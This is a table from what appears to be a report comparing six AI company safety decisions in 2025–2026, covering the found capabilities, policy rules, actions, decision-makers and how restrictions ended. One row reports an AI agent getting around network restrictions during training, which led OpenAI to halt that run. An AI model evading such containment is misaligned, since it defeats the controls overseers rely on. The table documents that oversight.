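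The table gives the answers for all six cases. Where a company hasn't named the people responsible, the table lists whoever the company's policy assigns the decision to.

| Case | What the company found | Existing rule and what it demanded | What the company did | Who decided | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Evaluations couldn't rule out significant help with weapons | Yes: apply ASL-3 safeguards unless the model is shown to be below the threshold | Released the model with the safeguards | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing; similar filters remain in place |
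| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI treated the model as High for cyberattacks | Yes, but disputed: safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Released the model and argued that the requirement didn't apply | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No restriction under the disputed clause |
| Astra, August to September 2026 | Evaluations couldn't rule out, and later confirmed, Critical cyber capability | Yes: extra safeguards, and a halt if a Critical model lacks them | Paused some work, expanded monitoring, then released the model with limits on its strongest cyber functions | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Work resumed as it met the new security requirements; some access limits remained at release |
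| OpenAI's training delay, September 2026 | An agent got around network restrictions | Partly: pause the affected activity after a serious alert | Stopped the run, then paused other work on its most capable models | OpenAI; individuals not named | OpenAI required a confirmed repair and more attack testing; training resumed on 1 October |
| Automated research threshold, November 2026 | Anthropic expected progress fast enough to meet the threshold | Yes: plans for records, security research, alignment assessments and reports, with no automatic pause | Told investors and began evaluating the implications | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No restriction imposed |
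| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 to January 2027 | Security and alignment fell short of a new internal standard | No published rule required a delay | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Still in force in early December; Anthropic will judge its progress in January |
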